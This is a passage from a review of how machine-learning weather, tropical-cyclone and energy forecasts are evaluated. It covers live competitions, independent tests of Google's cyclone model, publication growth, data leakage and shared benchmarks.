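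The same model, MicroDuet, had the highest score averaged over the three variables in both seasons and at both ranges. It comes from MicroEnsemble, a team from Microsoft, the start-up Rhiza Research and several universities. MicroDuet corrects ECMWF's physics-based forecast with two methods. One adjusts for the physics-based model's recent errors, and the other uses a transformer to adjust the whole ensemble.

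MicroDuet's lead is unlikely to be luck. If all 37 teams in the second season had been equally good, the winner of the first would have had about a 3% chance of winning again. The team's own page, *AI Weather Quest*, reports that MicroDuet has twice the skill of ECMWF's forecast with the usual statistical correction. The corrected forecast is a fairer baseline than the raw one, but doubling a small skill score may reduce the error only slightly. An increase from 0.03 to 0.06, for example, would reduce it by about 3%.

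Talib and colleagues also compared the best model of each type with ECMWF's physics-based forecast, week by week. MicroDuet was significantly better for every variable at both ranges. The best data-driven model (a version of ECMWF's own AIFS) and the best hybrid model showed few significant improvements except for precipitation. They conclude that very few machine-learning models significantly outperform the leading physics-based ones, and that these few rely on physics-based forecasts as inputs.

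This comparison favours the AI models in two ways. Talib and colleagues chose the best model of each type using the same weeks they tested it on, so some of the AI model's lead may be luck. They also checked the forecasts against ERA5T, the preliminary version of ERA5 released within days, which may favour models trained on ERA5. The data-driven model clearly did better only on precipitation, one of ERA5's weaker variables, and a test against rain gauges would show how much of that gain is real.

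ECMWF sets the competition's rules, does the scoring, supplies the main physics-based baseline and enters a team of its own. To let others check the results, it publishes the scoring scripts and, after each season, every submitted forecast, as it did in *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026). So far, its own team has not come first in any season for which ECMWF has named the leaders.

### More skilful models, mostly new ones

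By the end of the first forecasting year, more than 45 teams from over 20 countries had taken part. ECMWF (2026) reports that more models beat climatology as the year went on, and that combining several models continued to help. The leading teams also changed. For March to May 2026, ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists SBUHybrid, IgnisNeuralis42 and CMAandFDU (the joint team of the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University) as top scorers. MicroEnsemble is not among them, though it presented again at the annual review in September, alongside CMAandFDU and CLINT.

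ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reports that much of the growth in the number of skilful models came from newly introduced models. Talib and colleagues had taken the increase from five to seven as a sign that teams were improving their systems, but in August 2026 a member of the competition's advisory board asked whether it might have come from new participants instead. Talib then counted the models with a positive score in each week and marked those that had taken part in at least 80% of weeks. The number of skilful models in this group had stayed fairly stable.

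The number of models that beat climatology can rise just because more models enter, even if the typical model is no better than before, and a few will do so by luck. Some weeks are also easier to forecast than others. Talib's analysis found particularly high skill during the current phase of the El Niño cycle and during recent heatwaves outside the tropics.

Experienced teams may still have learned from earlier seasons, because the analysis tracked models, not teams. If a team replaced an old model with a better one under a new name, the replacement would count as a new model. Tracking each team's best entry from season to season would show whether experienced teams improved.

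The competition also exposes practical problems that testing on archived data can hide. MicroEnsemble had to produce its forecasts at weekends because ECMWF's physics-based forecasts arrived late. In an archive, those forecasts would have been available from the start, much like the unpublished power forecasts in Alfalah's study of electricity prices.

For the second year, ECMWF is adding regional scores and forecasts of tropical storm days, and it will show each model's type. It also plans to add an average of the data-driven models as a benchmark. Averages of several models are often hard to beat, so the comparison should show whether a winning AI model performs better than its competitors combined.

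### AI models in daily use

At shorter ranges, weather services already issue AI forecasts every day. ECMWF has run AIFS alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. When AIFS launched, ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put AI versions of its global model and ensemble into operation in December 2025. NOAA reported that the AI ensemble's forecasts stayed skillful for 18 to 24 hours longer than those of the physics-based ensemble.

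Both agencies were describing their own models, and "up to 20%" refers to the most favourable measure. The comparison by Ben Bouallègue and colleagues showed that the physics-based model still forecast temperature as well as AIFS or better in many places.

The contrast between AI models' strengths and weaknesses is sharper for tropical cyclones. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* tested a model, trained in the same way as the operational AIFS, on storms from 2022 to 2024. The model predicted the storms' tracks much better than a version with less training, but it made the storms far too weak and predicted their intensity less accurately than the physics-based model did.

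Part of the cause was a training stage called rollout, in which the model forecasts several steps in a row from its own output and learns from the errors that build up. Like other training on squared error, rollout rewards smooth forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. A version trained without rollout kept most of the improvement in track forecasts. Its intensity forecasts were about as good as the physics-based model's, and better beyond 36 hours.

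In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report that AI weather models still tend to underestimate storm strength, and propose a second AI step to correct this. A weather service can therefore reasonably use an AI model for a cyclone's path and a different one for its winds.

### Live scoring

WeatherBench 2 tests models on public data from past years, so developers who keep choosing the design with the best score gradually tailor their models to those years, as they would to a validation set. A live test avoids this because new data arrives every day.

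Brightband, a company that develops AI weather forecasts, runs *Operational WeatherBench*, which scores AI and physics-based models daily with standard measures and ranks them side by side. The company has an interest in how AI models rank, but it publishes the tools it uses, so sceptics can repeat the calculation. A ranking over a few weeks partly reflects the weather of those weeks, so staying near the top through several seasons is better evidence of a model's skill.

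Researchers running a real-time test still have to choose how to score the forecasts. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), Google's paper on its newest weather model, compares the model in real time with the ensemble version of AIFS. It scores the two models against different estimates of the current weather, using AIFS's own starting state for AIFS and that of HRES for WeatherNext 3. For conditions near the ground, it scores both on a 0.1-degree grid, so Google's researchers had to interpolate AIFS's forecasts from 0.25 degrees.

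Interpolation can't add the hills and coastlines that a finer model represents, though adjusting temperatures for altitude reduces this problem. The comparison is fair for someone who wants to know which product supplies fine local detail, but it is weaker evidence of which model better predicts how the weather will develop.

### Google's cyclone model in two hurricane seasons

Researchers can test cyclone forecasts without treating reanalysis as the truth, because forecasting agencies compile a record of each storm's position and strength from observations. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), part of NOAA, also scores its own forecasts and those of the available models every year under long-standing rules. DeMaria (2024) used the same procedure to test earlier AI models' forecasts up to seven days ahead, before forecasters relied on those models.

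In June 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) opened a website with live forecasts from its experimental cyclone model, now called WeatherNext Cyclones. Google DeepMind had trained the model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The National Hurricane Center first tested the new AI tools with its partners, then began using them as guidance during the season, its science operations officer, Wallace Hogsett, told the National Weather Service (2026).

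The National Hurricane Center found in its review of the 2025 season that its official track forecasts were more accurate than their five-year average at every lead time. They generally beat the physics-based models and the usual multi-model averages. Google's ensemble average was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts at short lead times. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, NOAA ranked Google's model first among the individual models by a considerable margin and rated it comparable to or slightly better than the official track forecast.

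Intensity was harder to predict in 2025. Many storms strengthened rapidly, and the errors in the official intensity forecasts were larger than their five-year average. The official forecasts still predicted rapid strengthening better than the models did.

The official forecast is the most demanding baseline for a cyclone model and the most relevant, because people act on it. But forecasters saw Google's prediction before they issued their own, so this baseline isn't independent of the model. A good AI forecast could improve the official one, so a narrow lead over the official forecast may understate how much the model contributed.

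Google's model kept its lead in 2026. Up to 6 September, it had the lowest average track errors of any publicly available guidance in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). It also beat the NHC's official forecasts. In early October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while Google's model predicted from the outset that it would reach the western Florida Panhandle. The hurricane made landfall there, near Destin (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

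Isaias is one storm, and it became news partly because the AI forecast was right, so the averages over two seasons are much stronger evidence. Those averages apply specifically to Google's model, and Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, warns against assuming that its competitors are as good.

Some of the people who score the model also helped write Google's paper on it. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who supplied the 2026 figures, is a co-author, as are Hogsett and DeMaria. They have an interest in the outcome, but they would have little room to favour the model because the storms' positions are public and the scoring rules are older than the model.

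### The University at Albany's test of 385 storms

A team at the University at Albany carried out a more independent check, which began as a project in a graduate class taught by Brian Tang. *Geophysical Research Letters* published the results in November 2026. The study covers 385 tropical cyclones worldwide between June 2022 and May 2026, as the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 reports in *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026).

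Google's model was more accurate overall than NOAA's current hurricane models at predicting both track and intensity one to five days ahead. Beyond one day, it was about as accurate as professional forecasters. It was also at least as reliable as the leading tools at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 35 miles per hour (56 km/h) within 24 hours, and it raised fewer false alarms.

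The team found that the model tended to underestimate the peak strength of storms, that its accuracy varied from ocean to ocean, and that its range of possible outcomes was too narrow.

Averaging an ensemble can lower the forecast peak even if every member is realistic. Suppose one member has winds of 130 knots on Tuesday and 90 on Wednesday, and another has 90 on Tuesday and 130 on Wednesday. Both peak at 130, but their average is 110 on both days. Users can avoid this by looking at the individual members, but that helps less if the ensemble is also too narrow, because too few members will then reach the strength of the most extreme storms.

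Low forecast peaks and few false alarms may also have the same cause, as in the dispute over record-breaking weather. A low peak is probably the more serious fault for an emergency manager, because wind damage rises steeply with wind speed.

The Albany study is independent, but much of it is not a real-time test. The sample covers four years, and Google's model issued public forecasts only in the last of them, so the team evaluated the earlier storms using forecasts made after the fact. Google's own evaluation starts in 2023, and if the developers used 2022 data to build the model, the storms from the second half of that year may be a less reliable test. Separate results for storms after June 2025 would avoid both problems.

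### How the developers' claims compare

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that the model provides an extra day of useful warning, because its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. If errors grow in proportion to the forecast range, the model's three-day error is about a third smaller than that of earlier models.

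| Test | Storms | Issued in advance? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2023–2024 | No | More than a day's advantage over other leading models |
| National Hurricane Center | 2025 season | Yes | Slightly better than official track forecasts at short range |
| WPLG Local 10, from Franklin's figures | 2026, to 6 September | Yes | Lowest average track errors, ahead of official forecasts |
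| University at Albany | June 2022 to May 2026 | Partly | Better than NOAA's hurricane models, similar to forecasters beyond one day; peaks too low |

The outside tests support Google's main claim that its model beats the leading physics-based ones. Its advantage over the official forecasts looks much smaller, because human forecasters combine many models and correct for their known faults. Taking "an extra day" to mean that the public would get warnings a day earlier would therefore overstate the benefit.

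A referee for *Nature* had also tested the model's live forecasts before the publication of Alet's *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), the paper behind the announcement. In the peer-review file, the referee calls live forecasts "significantly harder than standard ML evaluation". The model still predicted intensity and rapid strengthening better than existing models did.

The same referee objected to part of the paper's scoring. Following the NHC's guidelines, Google's researchers compared errors only when every model had predicted a storm and the storm existed. A model that rarely predicted storms could miss many of them and still get an excellent score on the few it predicted, so the referee also asked for each model's hit rate. The objection applies to any comparison under these rules, including the NHC's own, and it matters most for forecasts made before a storm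 has formed.

The announcement also describes the model's faults less fully than the outside tests do. It presents the move from 50 to 1,000 ensemble members in 2026 as a way to capture rare events such as rapid intensification. More members help estimate small probabilities, but they can't correct an ensemble whose range is too narrow. If the model gives a storm stronger than 140 knots a probability of 1% when the true figure is 5%, a thousand members will only estimate the 1% more precisely.

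Google's researchers have since reported the same kind of fault themselves. *WeatherNext 3* has slightly but consistently smaller track and intensity errors than its predecessor, but its ensembles are even narrower for cyclone intensity and size, possibly because the larger model overfits the limited number of past storms.

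## Publication pace and reporting standards

Live tests take time because a hurricane season or a monsoon comes only once a year, while papers appear much faster. The pace of publication could explain the field's weak baselines and data leakage in tests only if these faults became more common as the literature grew.

### How many papers

Researchers estimate the pace of publication by searching Web of Science or Scopus, two large indexes of journal articles, for combinations of words. Niculae, Oprea and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Role of Machine Learning in Climate Research Publications*, searched for climate and machine learning. *AI in extreme weather events prediction and response* (2025) covered extreme weather, and Kleinebrahm, Berrisch and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Arena*, covered energy forecasting. Narrower counts come from *AI in the Era of Climate Change*, *Evolution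 of AI in Grid-Connected Renewable Energy Systems* and Eos' *The AI Revolution in Weather Forecasting Is Here*.

| Subject and source | How the count was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and machine learning (Niculae and colleagues) | Web of Science, open-access articles in English, to October 2024 | About 7,500, nearly a quarter of them from 2023 |
| Extreme weather and AI (*AI in extreme weather events prediction and response*) | Web of Science, 2015–2024, after screening | 8,642 |
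| Climate change and AI (*AI in the Era of Climate Change*) | Yearly totals of documents | 60 in 2017, 422 in 2023 |
| Short-range weather forecasting with AI (Eos) | Informal Web of Science survey of five weather variables | Single digits per variable in 2010, hundreds by 2022 |
| Energy forecasting by any method (Kleinebrahm and colleagues) | Scopus, words in the title, abstract or keywords | More than 2,400 in 2025 alone |
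| AI in grid-connected renewables (*Evolution of AI in Grid-Connected Renewable Energy Systems*) | Scopus, 2014–2025, after screening | 232, with a sharp rise after 2020 |

Adding these totals would count some papers twice, and each search has its own limits. Niculae and colleagues left out all paywalled articles. The energy count includes forecasts made without machine learning. A third of the extreme-weather articles are about floods, and only 18%, or about 1,500, are mainly about forecasting the weather. Many of the climate papers map forests, crops or species.

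The counts agree more closely on growth. Niculae and colleagues report an average of 37% a year since 2004, and the rise from 60 documents to 422 is equivalent to 38% a year. At these rates, a literature doubles in just over two years. The energy figure amounts to more than six new papers a day.

Language models may be increasing the number of papers researchers produce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites research that links signs of AI-assisted writing to 36 to 60% more papers a month on three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review. This association doesn't establish that AI assistance caused the increase, because prolific researchers may also be the quickest to adopt new tools.

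### What speed could do to evaluation

Rapid growth strains peer review even when everyone does a fair share. Suppose that the experienced reviewers are the people who were already publishing two years ago, and that their number rises in step with the number of papers. In a field growing by 37% a year, the ratio of this year's papers to those of two years ago is

$$1.37^2\approx 1.88$$

Each experienced reviewer then has 88% more papers to read than in a field of constant size, unless editors turn to newcomers. That excess stays at 88% as long as growth stays at 37%, so the overload could keep standards low without lowering them further each year.

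A very large literature is also hard to summarise critically. The extreme-weather review used a program to sort its 8,642 articles by the words in their titles and abstracts, and did not formally appraise their quality. It still concluded that AI can make extreme-weather prediction more reliable. Abstracts rarely mention bad results, as McGreivy and Hakim found in fluid simulation, so a review that relies on them will tend to be too optimistic.

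Researchers in a hurry may copy a test set-up, including its mistakes. Kleinebrahm and colleagues name three studies of day-ahead electricity prices that use wind and solar forecasts from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E publishes those forecasts after 6 p.m., hours after the auction closes at noon. Some traders may have had equally good forecasts by noon, but researchers seldom state that assumption. Because the ENTSO-E data are public and convenient, others could easily repeat the set-up without noticing when the forecasts are published.

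Kleinebrahm and colleagues see the lack of shared tests as the bigger problem. Most energy papers use their own period, market and data preparation, so the gains they report are hard to compare.

Researchers also have career incentives to publish quickly. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.84 times as many citations, and become project leaders 1.37 years earlier. AI may not be the cause, because well-funded scientists may be more likely to use it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that the measures that rise with AI use are the easiest for institutions to count, not those that reflect a study's value to society. Running a stronger baseline takes time and may shrink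 the headline result, so researchers competing to publish first have an incentive to skip it.

### Models that change before the tests appear

Outside researchers can usually start testing a model only after its release, and by the time they publish, its developers may have replaced it. In October 2026, the joint study of record-breaking weather tested Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, both published in 2023, and Aurora, published in 2025. Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 that same month, and Google has already released its successor, WeatherNext 3.

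Messori and colleagues searched Web of Science on 30 October 2026 and found 646 unique entries on AI, weather forecasts and extremes or records. Only 73 passed their screening, which required a quantitative comparison between AI and physics-based forecasts of extremes. Of the handful that dealt with record-breaking events, nearly all tested models that give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error. Independent tests of newer generative models, which produce a range of possible outcomes, were "largely lacking". The search excluded preprints, where Messori and colleagues knew of several conflicting results.

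This delay can mislead readers. While a model is current, perhaps nobody outside the company has checked the developer's claims, and by the time a careful criticism appears, the next version may no longer have the fault it describes. Anyone reading a 2026 evaluation should therefore look up the release dates of the models in it.

### Does quality fall as volume rises?

The most direct way to find out whether the surge in publications has affected reporting standards would be to apply the same audit to papers from before and after it. The audits by McGreivy and Hakim and by Hussein and colleagues each give one rate for a whole period, so they can't show a trend. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* surveys studies of AI use and research output, but those studies did not measure whether the results were correct.

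A proper comparison would need a large sample. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of papers with a faulty test in the two periods. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, auditors would need about

$$n\approx 7.84\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

papers from each period. If the share had risen from 50% to 60%, that would be about 384 papers per period, nearly six times as many as in the 66-paper rainfall review.

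The timing of known faults suggests that pace is not their main cause. The rainfall papers that lacked a simple baseline mostly date from 2020 or earlier, before the annual number of climate papers nearly tripled between 2020 and 2023. Wang and Wu warned about decomposition in 2016, and building researchers knew about heat from neighbouring rooms by the early 1990s. Hamill and Juras, cited by Furtado and colleagues, asked in 2006 whether apparent forecast skill was real or came from differences in the usual weather.

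Comparing fields also counts against a simple link between fast publication and weak evaluation. Global AI weather forecasting has moved very fast, but its leading developers compare their models with ECMWF's and test them on years after the training period. In building control, where field tests are still rare, most papers in the 2025 review used unreliable methods. One likely reason for the difference is that weather services have scored forecasts under shared rules for decades, whereas there is no standard record of what a house's old thermostat would have done. The comparison is rough because the leading weather teams also have far more money and computing power.

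Incentives could also cause both fast growth and weak tests. If employers reward quick, positive results, researchers will write more papers and check each one less, so the two trends will appear together even if neither causes the other.

Publication pace still matters because it multiplies existing faults. If half of all papers have a faulty test and output triples, the number of faulty papers triples, and newcomers have more bad examples to copy. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) also warn in *REFORMS* of a feedback loop, because findings that fail to replicate receive more citations than those that hold up. On this evidence, pace better explains why mistakes persist than how they began.

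### Checklists and model info sheets

REFORMS is a checklist for research that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers, mainly from computer science, mathematics, social science and biomedicine, agreed on its 32 questions. The questions fall into eight groups:

- the goals of the study;
- whether others can reproduce the calculations;
- the quality of the data;
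- the preparation of the data;
- modelling decisions;
- data leakage;
- measures of performance and uncertainty;
- the limits of the claim.

The first question on the checklist is which population or distribution the claim is about. Someone predicting power cuts would have to state whether the claim covers counties missing from the data on past storms or every county in the next storm. Authors can use the checklist while planning a study, referees can request a completed copy, and journals can require one.

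Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier proposed model info sheets, which deal only with leakage. Researchers fill in a template explaining why their training and test data are properly separate, why every input would be available in real use, and why the test data represent the cases the claim covers. A referee can then challenge a specific answer, but a wrong answer may still convince someone who doesn't know the data.

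Kapoor and colleagues support checklists with evidence from older ones, which improved how researchers report their work. Better reporting doesn't guarantee a better test. Researchers can state clearly that they tested a rain-forecasting model on a random split, and the split will still be wrong, though readers will be able to see the problem.

The REFORMS checklist also fits some of this literature poorly. Kapoor and colleagues exclude papers that only develop a new method, as many energy-forecasting papers do, though they say parts of the checklist could help there too. For commercial predictions that are soon proved right or wrong, they consider the actual outcome a better test than any checklist. The same reasoning favours live tests for weather and power forecasts.

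### A protocol for preparing climate data

A 2025 protocol by Furtado and colleagues covers one step in more depth, explaining how to prepare climate data for predictions from a few weeks to decades ahead. Two case studies show how much the preparation matters.

One study sorted daily pressure patterns over North America into recurring types, called weather regimes. Its main version produced six regimes. Scaling each grid cell by its own variability, instead of using one figure for the whole region, produced four. Calculating the average climate from 1979 onwards instead of from 1940 again produced six, but a high over the central United States replaced a low near Alaska. All three choices are defensible, so two teams could both report how well they predict "the weather regime" while predicting different things.

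The second case study used a small neural network to predict monthly temperatures in the US Southwest four months ahead. The careful version used data from 1900 to 1979 for training and from September 2002 to December 2024 for testing, with an 18-month gap on either side of the validation period. Furtado and colleagues then deliberately made three common mistakes, first separately and then together.

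The most harmful mistake was calculating the warming trend from the whole record instead of the training period alone. The trend was 0.029 °C per decade in the training period and 0.105 °C per decade over all the years, so the two trend lines move apart by about 0.34 °C between the end of 1979 and the end of 2024. Subtracting the steeper line produced a false reduction in the network's error.

Using the average climate of 1991 to 2020, which overlaps the test years, also lowered the error slightly, and removing the gaps between the three periods did too. The version with all three mistakes had the lowest error.

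The result for the gaps is less certain than the others because that version also trained on 20 more years of data, up to 1999, and part of its improvement may have come from that. Furtado and colleagues built the network to illustrate mistakes, so the size of the effects may not carry over to other models.

### Teaching people to avoid leakage

ECMWF teaches similar rules. Its course slides, *Machine learning validation* (Luise, Kuehnert and Dramsch, 2026), call random splits of time series "devastating on forecasting problems" and tell students to split the data immediately.

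The slides recommend processing the training and validation data independently. A student who took this literally might scale each set by its own average, whereas Furtado and colleagues recommend using the training data's average for both.

Courses and protocols can reach newcomers before they design a study, when mistakes are easy to fix. Neither the slides nor the protocol measures whether people who follow them go on to publish sounder tests. A journal could find out by asking a random half of its authors to complete a checklist, then having assessors who don't know which authors were asked check all the papers for data leakage.

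### Shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark gives every team the same test, so the evaluation depends less on each researcher's habits. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes one supported by the World Meteorological Organization. Eleven institutions have contributed ten-day forecasts from 122 start dates in 2024, using AI models, physics-based models and hybrids of the two. Teams can start a model from their own centre's estimate of the current weather, from ECMWF's, or from each in turn.

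The German weather service's physics-based model predicted temperatures about 5.5 km up less accurately than ECMWF's physics-based model when it started from its own centre's estimate of the initial conditions. When both models started from ECMWF's estimate, their errors were indistinguishable. In an ordinary comparison, without a common starting point, a weakness in the German service's starting data would have looked like a weakness in its model.

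Developers may also tune to a popular benchmark's test data by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose the versions are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, independently and along a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The best of 20 will then look about $1.9\sigma$ better than it really is, and the best of 100 about $2.5\sigma$ better. If $\sigma$ is 1% of the error, trying 100 versions produces an apparent gain of about 2.5%. Real versions resemble one another, so the effect is usually smaller.

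Such small effects now matter more. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* that improvements in the scores of global AI weather models are starting to slow. A false gain of 2% would matter little beside a real gain of 20%, but it could account for most of a reported gain of 3%.

Developers can also tune a model to the score. In WP-MIP, the China Meteorological Administration's AI model had the lowest RMSE for mid-level temperature after day seven, so a table showing only RMSE would have ranked it first. But it was also the smoothest model. By day ten, its upper-level winds had lost a significant amount of energy even in waves about 8,000 km long. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues think this is because the developers trained it to reduce errors all the way to day ten, which rewards smoothing. The German service's AI model, which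 learned only from three-hour forecasts, kept the most detail of the AI models, but its errors grew faster.

Dueben and colleagues expect the risk of overfitting to grow as evaluation influences development more. They use "overfitting" to describe any model, including a physics-based one, that performs well on everything its developers test and is therefore wrongly trusted on things they didn't test.

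Fixed benchmarks also go out of date. The organisers of WP-MIP chose 2024 as the test year because many AI models had trained on data up to 2022, with some further training on later years. New versions will train on 2024 as well, so it will no longer be a fair test of them. In energy, Kleinebrahm and colleagues point out that the method that performs best on prices from 2011 to 2018 may do badly in today's markets, which have much more wind and solar power.

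Their platform, Energy-Arena, uses new data every day, as real-time weather competitions do. Teams submit forecasts before a deadline, and the platform scores them over periods from one day to a year. It can also run simple baselines such as persistence. Because the data is new, teams can't tune to the test data, but they can still tune to the score. Entrants may also keep their methods and inputs private, so a winner's lead might come from buying a better weather forecast.

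Messori and colleagues call for a shared extreme-weather benchmark that would let readers compare studies directly. They also want studies to report record-breaking events separately from more common extremes. In November 2026 they knew of one such project, Extreme Weather Bench, which was still unpublished.
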